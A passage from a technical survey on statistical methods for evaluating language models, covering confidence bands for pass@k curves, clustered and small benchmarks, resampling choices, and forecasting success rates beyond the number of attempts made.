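Spending limits can also reverse a ranking when each model makes a single long attempt. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 160 accounting tasks with limits from $1 to $50 per task. At $1, Muse-Spark-1.1 led, meeting 47.2% of the grading criteria on average against 11.8% for Claude-Fable-5. At $50, Claude-Fable-5 led by 55.2% to 51.9%, but it spent an average of $32.36 per attempt against $5.25 for Muse-Spark-1.1. The 35-point lead at $1 is clear. Establishing the reversal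 would require an interval for the paired difference between the two models at $50, but the paper's tests at these limits only compare each model's results from one limit to another.

A band can also help a user choose a budget if the user can express each budget's cost in units of success rate. Sarkar and Baichoo subtract that cost from the middle of the band at each budget and choose the budget with the highest result. If the band contains the true curve and extends at most ε either side of its middle, the chosen budget's net value is within 2ε of the best possible. With their usual ε of 1/32, the shortfall could be up to 6.25 percentage points, and a narrower band would lower that limit.

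### Comparing many models

Nine models form 36 pairs. If each pair is tested at a 5% error rate and many of the models are equally good, some false differences are likely. For their main leaderboard, Benchek and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of reported differences that are false below 5%, and found 34 significant differences. The procedure suits a leaderboard, where a few mistakes are tolerable, but it does not limit the chance of making at least one mistake to 5%. Holm's procedure does, so it is the better choice if someone will single out one pair.

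The multiplier bootstrap can cover all pairs of models and all budgets together. In each draw, every item gets one multiplier, shared by all models, and the largest standardised deviation over all pairs and budgets is recorded. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) applied the same idea when comparing a system's performance in several languages with its performance in English, using the same redrawn items for all languages in each draw. Sharing the items preserves the correlations between comparisons, including those that arise because every comparison involves English.

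Such a band can also cover comparisons between groups. *Simultaneous confidence bands for contrasts between several nonlinear regression curves* (2015) describes how to compare a combination of two groups with a third. In an AI evaluation, this could be the average curve of two trained models minus the curve of their shared base model.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one statistical model to all the scores. This extends the paired standard error from two language models to many, but it assumes that all related items are equally correlated. The bootstrap estimates the correlations across models and budgets directly from the items.

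### When the test finds no loss

Failure to reject in a dominance test is not evidence that two curves are equal or that the trained model never falls behind. In the simulations described earlier, the test detected a loss like ProRL's only about one time in five.

At k = 128, for example, 22 of the 1,060 items were solved only by Skywork-OR1's base and 21 only by Skywork-OR1, so the estimated difference is almost zero. With DeepScaleR's critical value of 2.55, the band would run from about −1.7 to +1.5 points. The data are therefore consistent with a loss nearly as large as DeepScaleR's estimated deficit of 2.0 points.

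For the same reason, finding crossovers between two 1.5B models but not between two 7B models does not show that crossovers don't occur between larger models. Showing that would require a confidence band around the difference between the 1.5B and 7B difference curves, and the two pairs would have to differ in size but not in training method.

To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator must choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole band lies within that margin of zero. If the only concern is that training made a model worse, the lower limit just has to stay above minus the margin at every budget. Skywork-OR1 would pass at k = 128 with a margin of two points, but not with a margin of one.

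## Are benchmark items the kind of sample that the bootstrap assumes?

Both ways of bootstrapping a curve, redrawing items and giving each item a random multiplier, treat the items as independent draws from a wider population of tasks. Few benchmarks are built that way. Benchmark developers choose items because they are hard or recent, write many items from one template, or stop after a few dozen because good items are expensive. How much this matters depends on the quantity being estimated.

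### One set of results, two targets

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the items of a benchmark and never solves the other half. The model's score on the fixed benchmark has no sampling error, but with 100 items, the 95% interval for its population score runs from about 40% to 60%.

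Real results can come close to this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026; not the Zhou who studied RLVR) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

Treating the 495 runs under one prompt (99 problems, five runs each) as independent trials gives an interval of the wrong width, both for new problems of the same kind and for these 99. For GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval is 8.6 points wide, but it needs to be 18.2 points wide for new problems and only 4.1 for the fixed set. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the pooled interval was typically too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems, because pooling counts five near-identical results on one problem as five separate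 pieces of evidence. Pooling also treats lasting differences in difficulty as noise between runs, which typically made the interval too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed set.

Zhou and colleagues checked several methods on 1,000 simulated datasets with known success probabilities. These are the results for a simulated model resembling Qwen-Plus:

| Method for a 95% interval | Coverage of the population score | Coverage of the fixed-benchmark score | Width in points |
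|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all runs | 66.6% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Redraw items | 94.7% | 100% | 16.9 |
| Redraw items, then runs within each item | 95.6% | 100% | 17.3 |
| Keep items, use a formula for run noise | 34.7% | 93.6% | 4.1 |
| Keep items, redraw runs | 31.8% | 89.7% | 3.6 |

Redrawing runs as well as items counts the run noise twice, because each item's observed result already contains it. Here this widens the band only slightly, but for a pass@k curve, redrawing only the items is simpler and safer.

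Which models an evaluator can rank also depends on the target. Zhou and colleagues resampled the problems, using the same draw for every model, and could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard at the 95% level. One of those 12 pairs was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 69.1%, and Qwen-Plus, at 63.6%. If only these 99 problems matter, the paper's variance estimates give a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 8.6 points for Flash-Lite's lead. This is clear evidence that Flash-Lite is better on these problems, but the results do not establish that it would be better on new ones.

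For someone who cares only about the fixed benchmark, an item bootstrap therefore gives a band that is valid in large samples but wider than necessary. A crossover that the band supports also holds on the fixed benchmark, but the band can easily miss a crossover that a narrower one would establish.

To get the narrower band, the evaluator keeps every item and resamples only attempts. The obvious method is to redraw each item's n attempts with replacement. This shrinks the estimated variance of a success rate by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With five attempts per item, the interval is about 11% too narrow, which explains most of the shortfall in the last row of the table. For pass@k, redrawing attempts also distorts the estimate at budgets near n, as the next section explains.

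A variant of the multiplier bootstrap avoids redrawing attempts. The evaluator randomly splits each item's attempts into two halves and estimates the item's curve from each half, giving u_i(k) and v_i(k) for budgets up to n/2. The simulated error is

(1/m) × the sum over items of g_i × (u_i(k) − v_i(k))/2.

Both halves of the attempts are on the same item, so subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the item's difficulty and leaves only attempt noise. Half of this difference has the same variance and covariances across budgets as the noise in the average of the two estimates. The standard error is calculated from these half-differences, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. When two models are compared, u_i(k) and v_i(k) are differences in pass@k between the models, each calculated from half of each model's attempts.

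If the target is the fixed benchmark, the following problems with the choice of items don't matter, but the conclusion covers only the listed items. Ye argues that questions such as whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve are usually about a population.

### Items chosen for being hard or new

Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free LeetCode problems and dropped one because some responses were missing. As they point out, this is a census of the problems released in one period, not a random draw from a population. The interval for new problems is meaningful if later problems resemble these, but we can't tell from the results whether they do.

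A benchmark's score depends on its mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on tasks that make up three quarters of its work and 0.8 on the rest, so its average is 0.35. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds would give 0.5. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. Resampling cannot correct it either, because the redrawn benchmarks have, on average, the same mix as the original.

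Crossovers are especially sensitive to the mix of items because they depend on different items favouring different models. In the six-item example, model B's lead at k = 4 comes entirely from item 5. If only 2% of the tasks in actual use were like item 5, that lead would be 2 points instead of 17.

Selecting items by difficulty can create a difference between equally good models. In the earlier population, the success probabilities 0.3, 0.01 and 0 occur in equal shares. If a benchmark keeps only the items that one model failed on a first attempt, it loses many of the items with p = 0.3, and that model's true pass@1 falls from 10.3% to 8.2%. A second model, whose success probabilities have the same distribution but are independent of the first model's, stays at 10.3%. The gap of 2.1 points remains however many new attempts both models make, and a larger benchmark would narrow the band around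 the gap without removing it.

Weighting the items can help if the evaluator knows the mix of tasks in the target population. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew small subsets of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Giving every eligible repository an equal chance of selection lowered scores by three to four points relative to the full benchmark, and reweighting by difficulty removed most of this bias. A weighted average is still an average over items, so the bootstrap still works. But weighting can't account for kinds of task that the benchmark doesn't contain. It is better to define a large pool of tasks in advance and draw from it at random.

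### Items that share a source

Many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. If one item in such a group is unusually easy for a model, the others probably are too. The benchmark then carries less information than the same number of independent items would, and resampling items individually makes the band too narrow.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the shared variation within each group:

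clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/m²) × the sum of (y_i − ȳ)(y_j − ȳ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items from the same source. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, where 250 mathematics problems each appear in ten languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

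In the six-item example, suppose items 1 and 2 share a source, as do items 3 and 4, and items 5 and 6. At k = 1, the standard error of D(k) rises from 0.129 to 0.165, so model A's lead shrinks from 1.9 to 1.5 standard errors. At k = 4, the standard error falls from 0.167 to 0.152, because items 5 and 6 now lie on opposite sides of the average and their deviations partly cancel. Three groups are too few for a real analysis, but the example shows why one correction factor cannot correct the standard error at every k.

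Qiu found the same dependence on the budget in GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each school math problem by changing details such as names and numbers. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74 for pass@1 and 0.28 for pass@16. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates increased the standard deviation of the score 3.5-fold for pass@1 and 2.5-fold for pass@16.

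To build a band, the evaluator has to resample whole sources. In the multiplier bootstrap, all items from one source get the same multiplier at every budget, and the clustered standard error replaces the ordinary one. If the evaluator redraws sources instead, each drawn source keeps all its items and both models' results on them. When sources differ in size, the redrawn benchmarks can too, so each total score has to be divided by the number of items in its own redrawn benchmark.

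Correlation between items from the same source multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, the design effect, where V is the number of items per source and ρ is their correlation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to safety tests that generate many prompts from a few templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 526 independent ones.

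Pairing removes the part of the correlation that comes from difficulty common to both models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the third- and fourth-ranked models on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. The difference between their scores on one question had a correlation of only 0.0002 with the difference on another question from the same subject. The design effect was still 1.19 (90% interval 1.00 to 1.64) because each of the 14 subjects has hundreds of questions.

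Wider intervals don't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, used six pairwise comparisons from each of 200 literature contexts. Resampling contexts instead of comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

### Which groups to resample

Items can share sources at several levels. The 250 GSM-Symbolic templates that Qiu used come from only 100 original questions, so even the templates are not independent. When Qiu first split the templates into two sets that were meant to be separate, most of the original questions in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one. The evaluator should therefore group items by the highest-level source that could have been different in another version of the benchmark.

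Some groups of items are a fixed part of a benchmark's design. If every version of the benchmark would cover the same subjects in the same proportions, the evaluator should redraw items within each subject, which is called stratified resampling. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals had 58% coverage when each simulated benchmark took all its problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations, and 99% coverage when the mix of combinations stayed fixed.

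Choosing between these schemes means choosing a population, and the results alone cannot determine which one is right. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled whole subjects as a check on its item-level analysis, and one of its summary statistics changed from 0.459 to 0.921. The paper notes that its subjects are not a random sample of all fields of knowledge.

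The choice of resampling unit sometimes makes little difference. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflated the leader's score on SWE-bench Verified. The estimate was 1.12 points when they resampled all tasks together, 1.20 when they resampled within repositories, and 1.16 when they resampled whole repositories. The similar estimates are reassuring about the average bias, but they do not test the coverage of an interval, and 12 repositories are few to resample.

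### When there are too few sources

Resampling sources works only if the benchmark has enough of them. Qiu drew repeated sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and recorded how often 95% intervals for pass@1 contained the score on the full pool:

| Templates × problems per template | Coverage treating problems as independent | Coverage resampling templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
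| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

(Coverage in the first row exceeds 95% because drawing a large share of a finite pool leaves less uncertainty than the intervals assume.)

When 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified came from eight repositories, resampling repositories gave 91% coverage. Coverage fell to 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one. If all the tasks come from one repository, every redraw is identical and the interval has no width. No resampling scheme can fix this, because the sample contains no information about how repositories differ.

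That information has to come from elsewhere. Qiu estimated the correlation within sources from other questions, or from earlier systems' results on SWE-bench, and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With 10 templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the true value of 9.2. The correction raised pass@1 coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated designs. For pass@16, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10, so the method is not yet reliable for a whole pass@k curve.

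### Small and saturated benchmarks

Even when items are independent, confidence intervals can have too little coverage if there are few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals that rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 benchmarks for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals also had less than their nominal coverage.

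Much of the problem occurs when success rates are near 0 or 1. A model with a true success rate of 2% solves none of 100 items about 13% of the time, and both methods then give a zero-width interval at zero. The problem is milder when there are a few successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a safety test in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a failure. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%, while the normal approximation gives about 0.03% to 2.4%. The late part of a difference curve often depends on similarly few items.

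Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works better near 0 and 1, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with a prior distribution for the success rate. Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true rates from the uniform distribution it uses as its prior. With other distributions, its intervals were often too wide in small samples, but less so as the number of items grew. The advice is sound for a single score. They also say it is unclear how to build a CLT-based interval for pass@k over a benchmark. Averaging Chen and colleagues' estimator over items solves that problem for budgets up to n, but the small-sample errors remain.

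The clearest failure occurs when a model solves every item. Suppose that it solves all 30 items of a benchmark on the first attempt. Every redraw also gives 100%, so the bootstrap band has zero width. But if the true success rate were p, all 30 first attempts would succeed with probability p^30. The exact two-sided 95% interval excludes values of p for which this is below 2.5%, so its lower limit is

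0.025^(1/30) = 0.884.

The results are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 11.6%. The Wilson interval gives 11.4%, and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior gives 11.2%. True pass@k never falls as k rises, so the lower limit of 88.4% at k = 1 also holds at every larger budget. In this special case, an exact interval at one budget gives a band for the whole curve.

A similar calculation works for two models that solve exactly the same items at k = n. If they agree on all 30 items, the upper limit of the exact interval for their disagreement rate in the population is 11.6%. The true difference in pass@n could therefore be as large as 11.6 points in either direction, although the bootstrap band would be a single point at zero.

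The bootstrap is also less reliable when results barely vary. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 84 responses for each of 20 items. For one comparison of harmful responses, a large-sample formula gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap that recalculated the standard error in each redraw gave 0.18. A few redraws had so few informative results that their standard errors became unstable. The paper relies on the smaller p-value, but the large-sample formula is also doubtful with only 20 items. The disagreement suggests that the study cannot settle the question.

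These problems fade as the number of items grows, if results are not too close to 0 or 1. In the simulations in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), 95% multiplier-bootstrap intervals had coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target for benchmarks of 500 or more independent items. If the items come in groups, the number of groups matters more than the number of items.

### Attempts that affect each other

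The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that attempts at an item are independent. If a provider stores a response and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated, all attempts have the same result. For an item with p = 0.3, the observed pass@16 would then average 0.3 instead of 0.997. The item bootstrap still estimates the spread of these results correctly, but it centers the band on the wrong curve. An evaluator who keeps the items fixed would also get a band of almost zero width, because the attempts at each item don't vary.

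Drift causes a different error. Suppose that an item's success probability is 0.5 on half of all days and 0.1 on the other half, because the provider changes its servers. A user who makes two attempts on the same day succeeds at least once 47% of the time. An evaluator who pools many attempts from both kinds of day would estimate this rate as 51%.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such effects in their five runs. Average pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points between run numbers, and runs with neighbouring numbers did not agree more often than others. But the providers processed the requests in batches, in an unknown order, so this check could not detect gradual drift. It also could not detect a cached response that was returned all five times, because that looks the same as a very consistent model. The evaluator can guard against caching by turning it off where possible and checking whether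 long responses are identical word for word.

Drift is most harmful when one model runs before a change and the other after it. The change can then shift the whole difference curve, and because it affects all items together, adding items or resampling them differently would not reveal it. Alternating the two models' requests over time exposes both to the same conditions. If conditions vary from day to day, the evaluator can repeat the comparison on many days and resample whole days, but two or three days are too few to estimate this variation, just as two or three repositories are too few to estimate the variation between codebases.

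## What happens when the budget approaches or exceeds the number of attempts made?

Chen and colleagues' estimator works for budgets up to n, the number of attempts made at each item. Near that limit it remains unbiased but becomes noisy, and one common resampling method shifts the curve. Beyond the limit, the attempts no longer determine the curve, so an evaluator has to accept wide bounds or make assumptions about the items.

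### Nothing left to average at k = n

An item's estimate averages over groups of k attempts, but at k = n there is only one group, so the estimate can only be 0 or 1. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the variance of one item's estimate at both ends of the curve:

p(1 − p)/n at k = 1, and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n.

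For an item with p = 0.01 and 128 attempts, the standard deviation is 0.009 at k = 1 and 0.45 at k = 128.

Extra attempts restore some of the averaging. *QuestA* (2025), which trains reasoning models on augmented questions, makes at least 2k attempts per item for this reason. With p = 0.01 and k = 64, going from 64 attempts to 128 reduces the variance of the item's estimate from 0.249 to 0.105. Splitting the 128 attempts into two groups of 64 and averaging the results would reduce it only to 0.125. The estimator has lower variance because it uses every possible group of 64.

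Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that this noise makes pass@k unsuitable for ranking models. They ran eleven models on four small mathematics benchmarks and measured how many attempts per item a ranking needed to settle on the order found after 80 attempts. On one benchmark, rankings by pass@k (for k of 2, 4 and 8) needed about 70 attempts on average, against 44 for rankings by average success rate. On two other benchmarks, the pass@k rankings often never settled. But the final order was based on average success rate, which is pass@1. If two models' curves cross, a ranking by pass@8 should disagree with that order however many attempts the models make, so noise does not explain all of the gap.

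The extra noise near k = n does not invalidate a band that resamples whole items, as Yang's coverage simulations showed.

### Redrawing attempts shifts the curve

Some evaluators keep the items fixed and redraw each item's attempts with replacement. Suppose that a model solves an item once in 128 attempts. The item counts as solved at k = 128, but a redrawn set of 128 attempts misses the one success with probability

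(127/128)^128 = 0.37.

The item counts as unsolved in those redraws. The probability of this is 13% for an item with two successes and 5% for an item with three. No error in the other direction offsets this, because an item with no successes never gains one in a redraw.

The average over redraws has a simple form. Redrawing treats c/n as the item's true success probability, so the redrawn estimates average 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This is the plug-in formula that Chen and colleagues rejected because it is too low on average. In the six-item example, where each model made four attempts per item, redrawing attempts would centre the difference curve here:

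| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated D(k) | +0.250 | +0.083 | −0.083 | −0.167 |
| Average D(k) over redraws | +0.250 | +0.125 | +0.031 | −0.031 |

Most of model A's late deficit disappears because model B solved two items only once each, and redraws often omit those successes. Model A solved each of its four items at least three times.

The effect can be as large as the losses that evaluators are trying to detect. In Yang's comparison on 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR's base model solved 27 items exactly once in 128 attempts. Redrawing attempts would, on average, remove about ten of these from its solved items at k = 128, which lowers its score by 0.9 percentage points. DeepScaleR's measured deficit there was 2.0 points. (DeepScaleR's own rare successes would push the other way.)

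Redrawing attempts does little harm when k is a small fraction of n. Hariri and colleagues redrew attempts from pools of 80 to study budgets of up to 8, and their results closely matched simulations with fresh attempts. For an item with one success in 80 attempts, the estimate at k = 8 is 0.100 and the redraws average 0.096. For an item with one success in 128, the estimate at k = 64 is 0.50, but the redraws average only 0.39. Redrawing causes the same problem for the best score over several elicitation trials, since a redraw can miss the best trial but cannot produce a better one.

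Centring the band on the original estimate removes the shift, but an item with no successes still shows no variation in any redraw, although its true success probability may well be positive. Ye proves that no formula can estimate the attempt noise at k = n without bias. The average of any statistic computed from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the variance contains (1 − p)^(2n), which has degree 2n. The split-half method described earlier avoids this by stopping at k = n/2.

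Evaluators can still bound the noise. For one item, the variance at k = n is at most the probability of exactly one success in n attempts, a special case of an inequality that Ye uses. Attempt noise therefore gives a benchmark's pass@n a standard error of at most about √s/m, where m is the number of items and s is the number that the model solved exactly once. For DeepScaleR's base model, this is √27/1,060, or 0.49 percentage points. This figure applies only to the fixed-benchmark target.

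### Why more items cannot extend the curve

Chen and colagues' formula is undefined when the budget k exceeds the number of attempts n, because you can't choose 200 distinct attempts from 128. Singh and Singh show that a better formula would not solve this in general, because the data lack the necessary information.

In the simplest case, a model makes one attempt at each item and succeeds on half of them. Every item could have a success probability of 0.5, which makes pass@2 0.75, or half the items could have a success probability of 1 and the rest 0, which makes pass@2 0.5. Both possibilities produce the same data, however many items there are, but a second attempt at each item would distinguish them.

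The general argument uses the same idea. The chance of c successes in n attempts at an item is

C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c),

a polynomial of degree n in p. The share of items with each count therefore depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ over the population, which are called the first n moments. The failure rate at budget k is the average of (1 − p)^k, and for k above n this involves higher moments. Two populations can agree on the first n moments and differ on the rest.

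Singh and Singh, for instance, construct two populations that give identical counts with 64 attempts per item. The failure rate is 1/(k + 1) at every budget k in one population, but eventually falls exponentially in the other. The counts alone therefore cannot show whether a model's failures follow a power law at large budgets.

In some cases, the results do determine the whole curve. For example, if a model makes two attempts at each of very many items and always succeeds on both or neither, every item must have p = 0 or p = 1. The theorem also concerns populations of items rather than fixed lists. Repeating the study on a fixed list would eventually reveal every item's p, but would require more attempts.

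### How wide is the gap in practice?

Singh and Singh measured the missing information on data released with *Large Language Monkeys*, which contain 10,000 attempts at each item. They took the observed success rates as the true ones and calculated what an evaluation with unlimited items, but only 16 or 64 attempts at each, could establish about the failure rate at k = 1,000:

| Model and benchmark | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Range consistent with 16 attempts per item | Range consistent with 64 |
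|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the upper end of the range is between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lower end. These factors can mislead a reader who cares about pass@k itself. The largest, for the 70B model on MATH, corresponds to only 7.5 percentage points of pass@1,000, while the smallest, on CodeContests, corresponds to 27 points (from 22.5% to 49.7%).

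Sixty-four attempts almost determine the answer in all four cases, but only because the calculation assumes unlimited items. This assumption matters for GSM8K, where the entire failure rate at k = 1,000 comes from one item that the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. A new sample of 127 items might easily contain no such items, or two of them.

Items with p between about 1/k and 1/n cause most of the ambiguity, because the model rarely solves them within n attempts but often does within k. A large share of these items suggests that the ambiguity is high, but does not determine how high. When Singh and Singh kept a set of hard items fixed and changed only the success probabilities of the easy ones, the relative width of the range with 16 attempts varied by a factor of 28.

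### A simple band beyond n

Singh and Singh also give a bound that accounts for the limited number of items and requires only the number of unsolved items. Suppose 30 of 100 items remain unsolved after 64 attempts each, and the evaluator wants to know pass@640.

The exact 95% interval for the failure rate at k = 64 runs from 0.212 to 0.400. More attempts cannot increase the failure rate, so at k = 640 it is at most 0.400, and pass@640 is at least 0.60. This limit holds even if every unsolved item is impossible.

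For the other limit, let X be an item's chance of failing 64 times in a row. Its chance of failing 640 times is X^10. By Jensen's inequality, the average of X^10 is at least the tenth power of the average of X, so the failure rate at k = 640 is at least

0.212^10 ≈ 0.0000002.

Pass@640 is therefore between 0.60 and nearly 1. The upper limit applies if all items are equally hard. With p = 0.019 for every item, about 30% would remain unsolved after 64 attempts and almost none after 640.

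The interval at k = 64 is the only uncertain step and determines both limits at every larger budget, so the bound is a simultaneous band for all k ≥ n. Its lower limit stays at 0.60, while its upper limit is already 0.955 at k = 128.

Such a band is very wide because it ignores how often the model solved the other items. In simulated evaluations based on the CodeContests data, with 140 items and 16 attempts each, the typical lower limit for pass@1,000 was 10%, while the calculation with unlimited items gave 22.5%.

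### Using all the counts

Ye uses the full set of counts to construct intervals for a fixed benchmark. Let T_j be the share of items that a model solved at least j times. Any candidate set of success probabilities implies an expected value for T_j and a variance V/m for its random error. Ye keeps a candidate only if, at each of about 30 thresholds j, the observed T_j differs from the expected value by no more than

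√(2LV/m) + L/(3m), where L = log(2 × number of thresholds / 0.05).

The formula combines Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average for any sample size, with a Bonferroni correction over the thresholds. The true set of success probabilities passes all the checks with probability at least 95%. A computer then finds the lowest and highest values of a target, such as pass@1,024, among the candidates that pass.

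If the true set survives, the intervals for all such targets are correct simultaneously. A target can be the average over items of any bounded function of p, and the evaluator may choose it after seeing the results. Applying the method to pass@k at every k gives a simultaneous band that continues beyond n. The guarantee holds for any number of items and attempts.

Ye's interval does not make up for missing information when the budget exceeds the number of attempts. On the 1,060 competition problems with 128 attempts each, the interval for pass@1,024 is 88.5% to 100% for DeepScaleR's base model and 86.5% to 99.6% for DeepScaleR. The lower limits are close to the shares of items the models had already solved, 89.1% and 87.1%. The upper limits are close to 100% because an unsolved item may be hard rather than impossible. An item with p = 0.005 remains unsolved after 128 attempts 53% of the time,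 but after 1,024 attempts less than 1% of the time.

The interval for the difference in pass@1,024 (DeepScaleR minus its base) runs from −13.5 to +11.2 points. The data support a loss at k = 128 but don't show which model is ahead at k = 1,024. Part of the interval's width comes from combining two unpaired intervals, and Ye lists a paired version as an open problem.

The same 128 attempts are much more informative about other targets, such as the share of items a model solves at least half the time. The interval for that share is 67.0% to 72.4% for DeepScaleR and 56.9% to 65.3% for its base model, and the interval for the difference excludes zero.

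In simulations with 1,000 items, Ye studied targets that behave roughly like pass@20, pass@50 and pass@100. The typical interval was 14.9 points wide with 32 attempts per item, 6.0 points with 128 and 3.2 points with 512. With only 30 items, intervals for the target resembling pass@100 were 32 to 39 points wide. The method is also very conservative, since the true success probabilities failed the checks in at most 0.2% of simulated studies, although the design permits 5%. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new items would have to widen the intervals further.

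### What the failed bootstrap shows

Ye compared these intervals with a bootstrap that many evaluators would use by default. It replaces each item's p with c/n, calculates the target from those values, and redraws whole items to get a 95% interval. The bootstrap's coverage was clearly below 95% in 41 of 135 simulated settings. Each setting had only 15 to 30 runs, so a shortfall had to be large to count; with 30 runs, at least five intervals had to miss. When Ye drew attempts from the *Large Language Monkeys* data instead, coverage fell as low as 0% with 32 attempts per item, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512.

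The cause is bias in the estimate. Ye's target in these settings was the average of min(p/δ, 1), which rises in proportion to p until p reaches δ and then stays at 1. If δ = 0.01 and an item has p = 0.005, its true value is 0.5. In 32 attempts, the model fails every time with probability 85%, and the estimate is 0. A single success makes c/n = 0.031, which exceeds δ, so the estimate is 1. On average the estimate is 0.15. Redrawing items shows how much such estimates vary but does not move them towards 0.5.

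Estimating pass@k for k > n by using c/n as each item's success probability fails in the same way. For DeepScaleR's base model, the bootstrap interval for pass@1,024 is 87.1% to 90.9%, which is effectively an interval for pass@128. The calculation assigns p = 0 to every item with no success in 128 attempts, so those items count as unsolved at any budget.

None of this is an objection to the sup-t band for k up to n, because each item's pass@k has an unbiased estimate in that range, and redrawing items or giving them random multipliers does not shift its centre. Ye recommends Chen and colleagues' estimator with Yang's paired method for this range.

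### Buying a narrower interval with an assumption

Bounds such as 0.60 to nearly 1 are of little use to a company that has to predict how a model will behave over thousands of attempts. The usual alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of success probabilities, estimate its parameters from the counts and calculate the rest of the curve.

An older method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points are not independent, have different variances and may not follow a power law at the budgets observed. In their tests, the fitted line often predicted success rates above 100%.

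They assume instead that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely. The forecast is then

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. The method also directs each new attempt to the item with the fewest successes so far. This makes sense for large budgets, where easy items contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty. According to their formula for the ideal allocation, the most valuable items have p near 1/(2k). An impossible item would absorb attempts indefinitely, though, and the authors assume that none exists. Choosing attempts according to earlier results also means that Chen and colleagues' estimator is no longer unbiased, so an evaluator who wants a sup-t band should keep a separate set of attempts with a fixed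 n.

The case for this approach is its accuracy. Kazdan and colleagues made forecasts up to k = 1,000 for programming, mathematics and harmful-request benchmarks, using between about one and a hundred attempts per item. Across models and datasets, their forecasts were closer than those of the older methods to rates based on 10,000 attempts.

They acknowledge that the forecast need not approach the true curve, even with unlimited attempts, if the Beta family is wrong. This can happen even when a Beta distribution fits the counts well. Suppose a model makes two attempts at each of very many items from the earlier population, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.01 and 0 in equal shares. A Beta distribution with a = 0.39 and b = 3.40 reproduces the counts exactly. It predicts a pass@1,000 of 90%, above the true value of 67%, because a Beta distribution has no impossible items.

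Singh and Singh tested the Beta forecast on the 10,000-attempt data, fitting it to the counts that unlimited items with 64 attempts each would give:

| Model and benchmark | Failure rate at k = 1,000 (95% interval) | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
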